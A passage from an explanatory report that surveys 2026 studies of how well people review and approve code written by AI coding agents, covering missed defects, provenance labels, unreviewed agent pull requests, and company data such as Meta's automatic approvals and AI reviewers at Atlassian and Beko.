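Participants detected 32 of the 71 defects, or 45%, including those they noticed but failed to fix. They fixed 39%, which is the better rate to use in the earlier model of escaped defects, because in that model every detected defect gets repaired. At that rate, an approver would let through as few defects as the model's hypothetical author with a bot only if the agent's changes averaged no more than about 1.3 defects each.

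### Confidence, time and experience

Participants were almost as confident when they had missed the defect as when they had found it, so a team lead would learn little by asking developers whether they are sure. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

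Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was a little more informative. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The rating was useful mainly for comparing the same person's answers across tasks, since some people rate themselves higher than others do for the same amount of checking. Of the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed.

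Participants also spent longer on the defects they caught, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those they missed. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defects. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%), which suggests they were reading or thinking. Heart rate didn't distinguish success from failure, and eye movements didn't do so reliably.

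Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents weren't measurably better at checking it. Less skilled programmers weren't correspondingly less confident. An agent lets them produce code they couldn't have written themselves, and they may not be able to tell when it's wrong.

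### What a visible failure changes

When a check failed, a comment pointed out the problem, so participants no longer had to suspect that something was wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues also wanted to know whether a failure made people more careful afterwards. In interviews before the experiment, one person had said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things.

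The alertness seemed to last for only one task. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The researchers suggest that a failure gives people a reason to question the agent, and that a single success restores their trust. That would fit the older experiments on automation, in which people monitored a consistently reliable machine less closely.

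The researchers acknowledge that this result is fragile because the 11 cases came from just six people. The drop to 9% is also odd, because participants overall fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that half of the session. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, their success rate should have returned to about 40%. Chance probably explains some of the drop, unless a success straight after a failure makes people unusually relaxed.

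The improvement between the two halves of the session is better supported. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, then completed three more. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often. One participant who had unexpectedly failed a task suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions" and became more thorough. Practice may also account for part of the gain.

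At work, people may not learn about a missed defect until weeks later, if ever. The 28% from the first half may therefore reflect everyday conditions better than the 51% from the second.

### Recognising that something is wrong

People may be better at confirming that an AI's work is right than at noticing that it is wrong. Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result doesn't meet a stated condition. Some researchers have proposed that people review AI-written assertions instead of reading all the code, since the assertions are much shorter.

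Assertions can still be hard to judge. In the paper's example, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The AI-written assertion skips pairs of equal numbers, which are as close as two numbers can be. The assertion looks reasonable because a programmer would want to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it checks whether the values differ when it should check whether their positions in the list differ.

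The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. They weren't guessing entirely, since they accepted correct assertions more often than incorrect ones. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

The same figures mean people raised many false alarms. If 10 of 100 assertions were wrong, programmers would reject about 5 of those 10 and about 23 of the 90 correct ones at these rates, so fewer than one in five of their rejections would be justified. Farrag's calculation for AI reviewers showed the same problem. In practice, people who knew that most of the assertions were right would probably reject fewer of them, both right and wrong.

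Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. With an inaccurate explanation, programmers judged the assertion less accurately than with a good one, yet they were more confident than people who had no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99). This matters for pull requests because agents usually summarize their own changes. However, judging a one-line assertion is a different task from reviewing a change, and the assertions were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

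### Does it matter who people think wrote the code?

People might miss just as many defects in a colleague's code as in AI-written code. Researchers can test whether AI authorship itself makes a difference by keeping the code the same and varying the provenance label, which identifies the author as a person or an AI.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed code. The participants had an average of seven years of experience, and each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the original code before October 2021. The researchers told some participants that certain passages were the work of a fictional AI tool, while others saw the same passages without that label.

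Participants looked at the labelled code for longer. The label added about five seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made little difference on very short passages. However, their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length with or without the label. People who read line by line tend to make shorter jumps, so the researchers concluded that the reviews took longer without becoming more thorough.

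The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't count how many participants found them, so it is unknown whether the extra seconds helped. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. The extra time may also have come partly from the label's design, which highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether the AI had done what it was asked. A plain "AI-written" notice might have less effect.

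In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they reviewed all the code the same way. The other 12 said that what they looked for depended on what they expected from AI. Those who trusted it more focused on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on faulty logic. A label could therefore change which defects a reviewer finds without changing how many.

Some reviewers also gave human authors the benefit of the doubt. One game developer said that a person probably had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but that the same code from an AI would immediately look suspicious. If that attitude is common, people may judge a colleague's code too leniently and an agent's too harshly.

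In the largest experiment on review decisions, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 participants review a change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it (*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*). The revision was right or wrong, the code was simple or complex, and a label named a human or an AI as the source. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether people accepted wrong revisions or rejected correct ones. It may still have some effect, but a large one would probably have shown up with so many participants.

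People did accept wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes tended to be longer than others. If longer changes are also more complex, reviewers could accept more mistakes in AI-written code even if they treat AI and human authors alike.

Labels can still affect which code people prefer. For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), the researchers recruited 111 students and 14 professionals and analysed the 93 valid responses. Participants chose the better of two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them change their choices. AI models had written all the patches.

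Participants switched to the other patch 17.2% of the time when the researchers attributed their chosen patch to an AI, compared with 6.5% when the researchers attributed it to a person. The difference came from the students. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label. At the students' rate, they would have abandoned an "AI" patch only about five times, so the gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

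All the patches passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked that they fixed the vulnerability. The switches therefore show a preference for human authors rather than an ability to find faults. Most participants didn't seem to care much who had written the patches, since over 70% of their explanations for the final choice didn't mention it.

Results from earlier experiments are also mixed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students were slightly less likely to accept pull requests labelled as machine-written. The experiment predated modern language models and used an automated repair tool.

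Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code from a language model. Those who knew the code was AI-written searched more and did better on some measures. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the students couldn't reliably recognise AI-written code without being told. The study is the best sign that labelling code as AI-written can help people find defects, but the students were repairing short fragments and didn't have to decide whether to merge a change.

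### Why cautious reviewers still miss defects

Programmers say they are more careful with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written code, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI's change.

| Share of respondents | Human-written code | AI-written code |
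|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would approve mainly after reasoning through critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause the review if it was unclear who was responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey of reviewers, also found more reluctance to accept AI-written changes. It asked reviewers how willing they were to accept changes without asking for further explanation once the automated tests had passed. The difference was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does: 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned explanations from a human, so the true effect of authorship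 is probably smaller.

These answers are consistent with the experiments. People can block a change because they're unsure about it only if they feel unsure, and after most of their failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, they felt sure. A reviewer at the shop could honestly promise to stop any AI-written change that seemed doubtful and still approve "more than 50", because it didn't seem doubtful.

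Extra checks also need to be the right ones. The participants in that experiment nearly always did more than the required checks, but in only 35 of the 71 cases, their tests or questions produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They fixed the defect in 26 of those 35 cases (74%). The respondents who want to reason through critical cases themselves therefore seem to have a sound approach, provided they pick the right cases and have time to work through them.

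Caution may also make people stricter without making them better at telling good code from bad. A reviewer who blocks more AI-written changes of every kind will stop more defects but also more working code. Students in a study by Iannone and colleagues gave up working patches because of who had supposedly written them.

In the *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* survey, only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99.1% said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. The second figure includes people who had done so only once, and anyone who has reviewed colleagues' code for years could probably say the same. A more informative finding is that careful readers reported fewer such bugs, although this is only a correlation, and careless readers might also fail to notice some of the bugs they let through.

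The surveys and the experiments may differ partly because the cautious reviewers were more experienced than the people who missed defects. In the same survey, about half of the programmers with at least eight years of experience said they read every line, compared with 10–13% of those with less. More than half of Rahman and colleagues' respondents had over seven years of software development experience, whereas the people who missed most of the silent defects were mainly in their twenties.

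### Small files, students and short sessions

Some of the files in these experiments were of realistic length. Those used by Khojah and colleagues averaged 77 lines, while the median AI-written change at the company studied by He and colleagues had 66. But the researchers had removed the parts that depended on other files. Real changes often affect several files, and a mistake may be visible only to someone who knows how they work together. For example, the shop's shipping function looks fine until the reviewer learns that the database stores totals in cents. Since people accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex, they may well miss more in real projects than in these experiments.

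Defects could also be harder to find in real work because they are rarer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a third of the functions had a silent defect and another third failed visibly, so participants were often reminded that the agent made mistakes. Someone approving code from an agent that is usually right gets fewer reminders. How someone reviews four files in an hour is also weak evidence of how they would read their fifteenth pull request of the day.

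On the other hand, people may try harder when mistakes have consequences. One participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check a serious one more carefully. Someone who maintains a project also knows its rules better than a participant in an experiment does, and can put off reviewing a difficult change until the next day. Teams often have more thorough automated tests than the deliberately basic ones in this experiment, though a defect that gets past thorough tests may be harder for a person to find.

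Results from students and beginners probably underestimate how many defects senior programmers catch, because the advanced programmers did much better. They may also overestimate the effect of labels, if the difference Iannone and colleagues found between students and professionals is real. Khojah and colleagues studied only practitioners, but didn't measure whether those practitioners found the faults.

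None of the experiments had one group look for defects in AI-written code and a matched group look for them in human-written code:

| Experiment | What people reviewed | What they were compared with | Did it score their judgement of faulty code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | AI-written functions | No human-written code | Yes |
| Kaufman and Murali | AI-written assertions | No human-written assertions | Yes |
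| Khojah and colleagues | Human-written files | The same code without an AI label | No |
| Singh and colleagues | A proposed revision | Revisions with the other label | Yes |
| Iannone and colleagues | AI-written patches | The same patches with the labels reversed | No, all the patches worked |

Developers working without AI found 50% of the planted issues in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, but the 11-point gap between that figure and the 39% doesn't show whether defects are harder to find in AI-written code. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment were more experienced, and most of the planted issues concerned maintainability. Results also depend heavily on the defect. Within Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share fixed ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another.

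If reviewers treat the same code roughly the same whoever they think wrote it, as the label experiments suggest, then any disadvantage in reviewing an agent's work probably comes from something other than the name on it. The agent's changes may be longer or contain different mistakes, the reviewer may have no author to question, or there may be too many changes to read.

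## What do early data from repositories and companies show?

Coding agents have given people much more code to review, and at hundreds of companies reviews now take considerably longer. It is less clear whether more defects get through, because most studies of real projects measure comments, merges and waiting times. The broadest evidence is mildly reassuring, since bug reports per developer didn't change significantly at 655 companies after they adopted agents.

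### Does a person look at the agent's change?

Participants in the experiments knew they were supposed to check the code, but in a real project, someone may merge an agent's change without reading it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review by a person or an AI, 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers, and 15.9% had a person involved in the review.

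These figures alone don't show that people neglect AI-written code, because they may neglect one another's code just as often. Duma and colleagues therefore also looked at projects with pull requests from both agents and people:

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
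| Reviewed by AI and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Reviewed only by people | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones (the last two rows combined). The main difference is that people were much less likely to be the only reviewers when an agent had written the code.

The 61.4% figure comes largely from the other projects, for which the researchers had no human-written pull requests for comparison. About 74% of the agents' changes in those projects had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only about 10%. In some of these projects, a single developer may be directing an agent, with no colleague to review the result.

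Someone may have carefully read some of the changes that have no recorded review. If someone at the online shop reads the free-shipping change, tries an order of exactly 50 euros and approves it without writing anything, the change counts as unreviewed. Duma and colleagues could not distinguish these silent approvals from changes that nobody read. This affects both columns of the table, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the percentages, unless people silently approve agents' changes more often than colleagues' changes.

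Human reviews of agents' changes and human-written changes differed more in what people wrote than in how often they took part. In the shared projects, 25.9% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of those on human-written changes. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people wrote an average of about 1.4 comments on each agent change they reviewed and 2.4 on each human-written one. Both averages include brief remarks such as "thanks", so they don't measure how thorough the reviews were.

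Part of this gap comes from how the researchers sorted the comments. Their program classified a comment as an instruction if it contained an agent's name and a verb such as "fix" or "update". It would count "Copilot, fix this, an order of exactly 50 euros should ship free" as an instruction even though the comment reports a defect, while the same remark to a colleague would count as review. If all the instructions to AI counted as review, people would have written about 2.0 comments on each agent change they reviewed, compared with 2.4 on each human-written one.

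People might also become less careful after working with agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as the research on complacency would predict. But reviews by 228 developers in projects without agent activity changed in the same way. The agents therefore don't seem to have caused the change, although those 228 developers may have used AI without leaving a trace in the project records.

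The only large change Awan could link to agents was a 76.8% increase in the length of pull request descriptions. Developers also tested their code somewhat more. A longer description may help a reviewer understand a change, but in the experiment with AI-written assertions, people were more confident when they had an explanation, even if it was inaccurate.

### When only a bot comments

Qodo, which makes an AI reviewer, surveyed 609 developers and reported that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is on. That figure is plausible, since Duma and colleagues found no recorded human review for 69% of changes made by people, even in projects with many reviews. But Qodo's figure doesn't show that the AI reviews were good enough on their own.

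Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, tried to test this by comparing what happened to 2,456 pull requests. In each case, reviewers had commented without formally approving the change or asking for revisions:

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bots | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
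| Mostly bots | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Bots and people equally | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| Mostly people | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than replace them. They may be right, but merge rates are weak evidence for this. A low rate may mean that the bots found serious bugs. If no person comments on a change, that may also mean that nobody at the project is interested in it, however good the code or the bot's review is.

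The researchers suggest that useless comments contributed to the low merge rate. In 59 of the 98 pull requests that projects closed after only bots had commented, no more than 30% of the comments dealt with important problems. But the researchers didn't calculate the same figure for the 127 that projects merged. If those had just as many useless comments, the comments wouldn't explain why projects closed the others.

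They also used keywords for things like crashes, security and performance to help identify important comments. A comment that the shop's condition should be "50 or more" might contain none of these words and count as noise. Not all the bots were AI reviewers in the usual sense. The bot that commented on the most closed pull requests, 36 of the 98, was a GitHub security scanner.

The pull requests come from a dataset built around coding agents, so most of the code was AI-written. The study therefore mainly compares bots with people as reviewers of AI-written code, and provides little evidence of how well AI reviewers check human-written code.

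### More code and longer reviews at 655 companies

Company records cover private code and often show how long each step takes, but it is hard to tell which changes are due to AI. For example, a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, cited by He and colleagues, found that they opened roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. AI may have made them more productive, but they may also have used it more in weeks when they had more code to write.

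*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton, addresses this problem by comparing how a company changed after adopting coding agents with how other companies changed over the same months. The comparison is possible because companies adopted agents at different times. If pull requests rose by 50% at a company with agents and by 15% at companies without them, Chen and Stratton would attribute the difference to the agents.

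This works only if the companies would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that when a company adopts agents depends partly on how long it takes to complete security checks, legal approval and trials, which need not be related to its growth. The estimates would be too high if companies tended to adopt agents just before they would have expanded anyway.

The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams' work. The company checked the paper for confidential information but didn't review the science. Jellyfish (2026) promotes its product as a way to measure AI's impact, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though not obviously in a particular result.

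Chen and Stratton have updated the paper as agents have spread. The August version covers 718 companies up to March 2026. The November version covers 655 companies and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The estimated effects of adopting agents are:

| Measure | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
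| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant increase | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | More | +38.6% |

Estimates of the increase in finished work are still unsettled. In August, Chen and Stratton's data ruled out an increase of more than 12%, but by November their central estimate was 13.7%. Agents may have improved in the extra five months, and the set of companies also changed. In both versions, though, companies produced much more code but did not finish proportionally more work.

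One possible explanation is that tasks had grown larger, so counting them understated the progress. Chen and Stratton tested this in August by predicting how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, similarly found that large gains in coding shrank before the software reached users. They attributed this to the steps that still depend on people. Across four app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

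#### Did reviewers become less careful?

Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. So the pessimistic case in the earlier model of escaped defects, in which reviewers get more changes but no more time, doesn't seem to describe these companies.

Dividing these increases by one another suggests that review labour grew about 6% more than the number of pull requests and almost exactly as much as the number of lines. On average, a line of code therefore received about as much review as before. This is approximate, because each estimate has a margin of error and averages can hide teams that are badly overloaded.

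The same calculation suggests that the average pull request was only about 6% longer, so length explains little of the delay. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review then took 58.5% longer. The 58.5% figure is probably for elapsed time, including the author's revisions, because total review labour rose too little for reviewers to have spent that much longer reading each change. In the August version, a larger share of changes also needed revision.

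Nearly four in five of the companies had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. This fits the survey by Newman and colleagues, in which developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up. Hiring more staff might not help quickly either, because new employees take time to learn the code, and according to Woodruff's summary, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews.

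#### Did more bugs get through?

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, though the estimated change was slightly negative. If each developer also produced 35.7% more pull requests, bug reports per pull request would have fallen by about a quarter. Bug reports per finished task would have fallen by about 12%.

Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams respond to the extra code by approving it without proper review, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff now thinks reviewers are catching the defects in the extra code and sending it back, which would explain both the delays and the steady number of bug reports. The larger share of changes needing revision supports this explanation. But reviewers may also have asked for changes in style, and some of the extra code may have been waiting for review.

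Like reverts, bug reports miss defects that nobody has noticed, and a developer with an agent may fix a small bug without filing a report. Some defects in code from the summer of 2026 will be found only after the data end. The study has no data on outages, although one of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed mentioned some caused by AI-written code. That engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve code written by AI.

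Woodruff adds that companies that pay to analyse their engineering work may be more disciplined than most, and worries that their discipline won't last. Chen and Stratton project that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. This difference gives managers a strong reason to want faster reviews. A team can shorten the time to approval either by making changes easier to understand or by approving them with less scrutiny.

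### Meta's automatic approvals

Code has grown faster at Meta than at the average company in that study. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines per change merged by people rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. Together, these figures imply that lines per developer roughly tripled.

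Meta's reviewers haven't kept up. The share of changes that they review within 24 hours has fallen, though the paper doesn't give the amount, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta's response was RADAR, the system that reviews lower-risk changes and can merge some of them without a person. A typical change written by an agent has to pass several checks:

1. The kind of task must have a good record, with no production incidents in the past 60 days and few reverts or rejections. Some sensitive code is excluded altogether.
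2. A model trained on past changes must rate the change as low-risk.
3. An AI reviewer must find no sign of danger, such as a logic error or a security problem, and must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
4. The change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

Human-written changes go through a similar process, but the default risk limit is stricter. A person's change must be among the 5% with the lowest risk scores, while an agent's can be in the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% for types of task with a strong record. The looser limits apply to agents that do narrow, repetitive jobs such as removing unused code, and Meta can stop a whole type of job if it causes trouble.

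At Meta, RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These results don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because Meta gave it the safest changes.

A rough calculation shows how much that selection can matter. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with a setting that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of 1,000 changes cause incidents, the riskiest 100 would contain 6 of them and the other 900 would contain 4, giving rates of 6% and 0.44%. The risky group would have 13.5 times as many incidents per change before any review. RADAR's limits are stricter than that setting, so selection could explain much of the difference in incidents.

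The rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't approve. Some of these may never have been merged, and an unmerged change can't cause an incident. If none of them were merged, RADAR's rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high, but still well below the rates for other changes.

Experts at Meta examined each incident, and the paper's wording suggests they didn't think a human reviewer would have detected any of them. If so, the automatic approvals did little to reduce safety on these changes. It's hard to be sure, because the experts already knew about the incidents and had to guess what a reviewer would have noticed beforehand.

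Meta later relaxed one of its risk limits from the lowest 25% to the lowest 50% and reports that safety stayed stable. However, the paper doesn't give separate revert and incident rates for before and after the limit was relaxed. It also doesn't separate human-written from AI-written code changes, so the results can't show whether automatic review works better for one or the other. The researchers leave the rate of escaped defects to future work.

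RADAR saves time. The typical change handled by RADAR spent 35% less time in review than one that people reviewed. The paper also reports that the time until a change was closed fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a length of time can't fall by more than 100%. It probably means that changes reviewed by people took several times as long to close.

### What happened when companies added an AI reviewer

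Two other companies have published data on AI reviewers that comment on code but leave the decision to people. Both deployments began before coding agents were common, so people probably wrote most of the code, with or without an assistant. Speed increased at one company and decreased at the other.

#### Faster merges at Atlassian

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, used in more than 1,900 of its own projects. Several of the researchers work for Atlassian, so this is a company's evaluation of its own product. Atlassian released the product to customers in October 2025, according to its *developer productivity improved with rovo dev*.

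The tool gave the changed code, its description and the related task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. A second model removed comments that didn't fit the code, and a third removed those that developers seemed unlikely to act on. This left an average of 2.1 comments per pull request.

In one week of July 2025, developers changed the code in response to 38.7% of the AI's comments and 44.5% of human ones, a much smaller gap than in the studies of open-source projects. The last filter probably helped, because Atlassian had trained it on more than 50,000 earlier comments to predict whether a comment would lead to a change. Such a filter removes noise, but it may also remove correct warnings of a kind that developers tend to ignore. That would raise the adoption rate while the tool reported fewer real defects.

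The researchers also compared pull requests that had received AI comments with others in the same projects that hadn't:

| | Without AI comments | With AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 42,981 | 43,633 |
| Median time from opening to merging | 20.7 hours | 14.4 hours |
| Human comments per pull request (average) | 4.45 | 2.87 |

The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the size of the change or the people involved, so Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also looked at weekly figures for a year before the tool's wide release and about six months after it. Both the time and the number of human comments fell significantly after the release. The study had no comparison group of projects without the tool, so another change at Atlassian in those months could have contributed.

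Human reviewers wrote fewer comments when they had an AI alongside them, and they seem to have left out many that the AI wasn't making for them. Atlassian presents the fall as a lighter workload for reviewers, which would be good news if the AI had made the same points first. Such overlap can explain only a little of the fall, because in a separate test on 1,468 past pull requests, the AI made at least one comment that matched a human one in only 7% of cases.

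The code may have been better by the time reviewers read it, because authors had tidied it up while responding to the AI. That would mean fewer defects escaped review. Reviewers may also have looked less closely because the AI had already checked the code, like the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot. In that case, more defects would have escaped. The study didn't count the defects in the code or those that escaped review.

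Developers' feedback was mixed. One said the tool had caught a typo "which could have broken the functionality". Another complained that it had mistaken JavaScript for PHP, a different programming language.

#### Slower merges at Beko

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) found that the average time to close a pull request at the appliance maker Beko rose by 42% after the company introduced an AI reviewer, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The study analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, 1,568 of them from after the change. The tool was a version of Qodo's open-source reviewer that ran on GPT-4.

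The average conceals large differences between the projects:

| Project | Closing time before | Closing time after | Human comments before | Human comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online sales portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| AI platform | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The number of human comments per pull request didn't fall significantly overall, but it fell by more than three quarters in the one project that became faster. The AI reviewer may have dealt with the problems there, leaving people with little to add, or people may have stopped looking for more. One developer worried that reviewers might assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

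Beko's tool left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, and the company required authors to label what they had done about each one before merging. This could explain much of the delay. If authors spent the extra time fixing real defects, it was worthwhile, but some of the suggestions were irrelevant or wrong. Developers also complained that each fix triggered a new review, with comments that became less and less useful. The data run through the summer, when many people were on holiday, which may also explain part of the slowdown.

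Developers labelled 73.8% of the AI's comments (about 1,040) as "resolved", which was meant to show that they had made the suggested change. But Cihan and colleagues counted only 157 updates to pull requests after review comments. The labels could still be right, because one update can address several comments. The researchers acknowledge that some developers may have chosen "resolved" for suggestions they hadn't followed. Every comment needed a label before the code could be merged, so this would have been the easiest way to get past a comment they didn't want to discuss.

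Of the 22 developers who answered a survey, 14 thought the AI reviewer had slightly improved the quality of the code. The researchers didn't check this against the number of bugs that users or colleagues later found.

The contrast with Atlassian may reflect how long pull requests already took at each company, rather than a better reviewer at Atlassian. A typical pull request at Atlassian took most of a day without AI comments, probably because much of that time was spent waiting for a colleague, so an immediate response could save hours. In two of Beko's three projects, the average pull request closed in about six hours or less, and labeling a few extra comments could easily take more time than the comments saved.

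### Which of these studies counted escaped defects?

None of the studies followed individual changes to see which defects remained after review. The closest substitutes are the bug reports in Chen and Stratton's data and the reverts and incidents at Meta.

| Source | Arrangement | Measure | Result | Escaped defects counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | People and AI review agents' and people's code | Any recorded human review, in the same projects | 30.1% of agents' changes, 30.8% of people's | No |
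| Chowdhury and colleagues | Bots or people review mostly AI-written code | Share merged | 45.2% with only bots, 68.4% with only people | No |
| Awan | People review code before and after agents arrive | Speed and detail of reviews | Same decline in projects without agents | No |
| Chen and Stratton | Mostly people review code at companies that adopt agents | Time to approval; bug reports per developer | 56.1% longer; no significant change | Partly, through bug reports |
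| Adams and colleagues | AI reviews and can approve low-risk code by agents and people | Reverts; production incidents | A third and a fiftieth of the rates for other changes | Partly, but only for safer changes |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | AI comments on mostly human-written code, people decide | Comments that led to changes; median time to merge | 38.7%, compared with 44.5% for people; 31% shorter | No |
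| Cihan and colleagues | AI comments on mostly human-written code, people decide | Comments labelled resolved; average closing time | 73.8%; 42% longer | No |

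## Can human approval of AI-written code be made more reliable?

Human approval of AI-written code can probably be made more reliable, though no experiment has shown by how much. The most promising remedies give the approver something definite to compare the code with, such as a precise statement of what the code should do or a test that somebody else wrote. An AI check before the human one also stops some faulty changes, but in a November 2026 experiment even the best combination of model and setting accepted 45% of the faulty changes. The evidence for most other remedies comes from developers' opinions or from research outside software.

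### What developers say helps

The largest collection of opinions comes from *Level Up!*, for which Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at one large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They chose most interviewees for their heavy review loads and sampled the survey group at random.

In the survey, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with pull requests since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Developers also reported more oversized changes and more authors who couldn't explain their own code. Forty-seven percent said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". But descriptions had improved, and more people said missing context had become rarer than said it had become more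 common.

The 82% who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than the rest. The researchers suspect that overloaded people turn to AI, so this doesn't show that AI review is useless, but it also gives teams no reason to expect AI to clear their review backlog.

Developers also chose the two most helpful strategies they had come across:

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
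|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers learn what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only once a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
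| Reviewers learn how the author made the change, including any use of AI | 18% | 10% |
| The team holds meetings about review culture | 22% | 3% |

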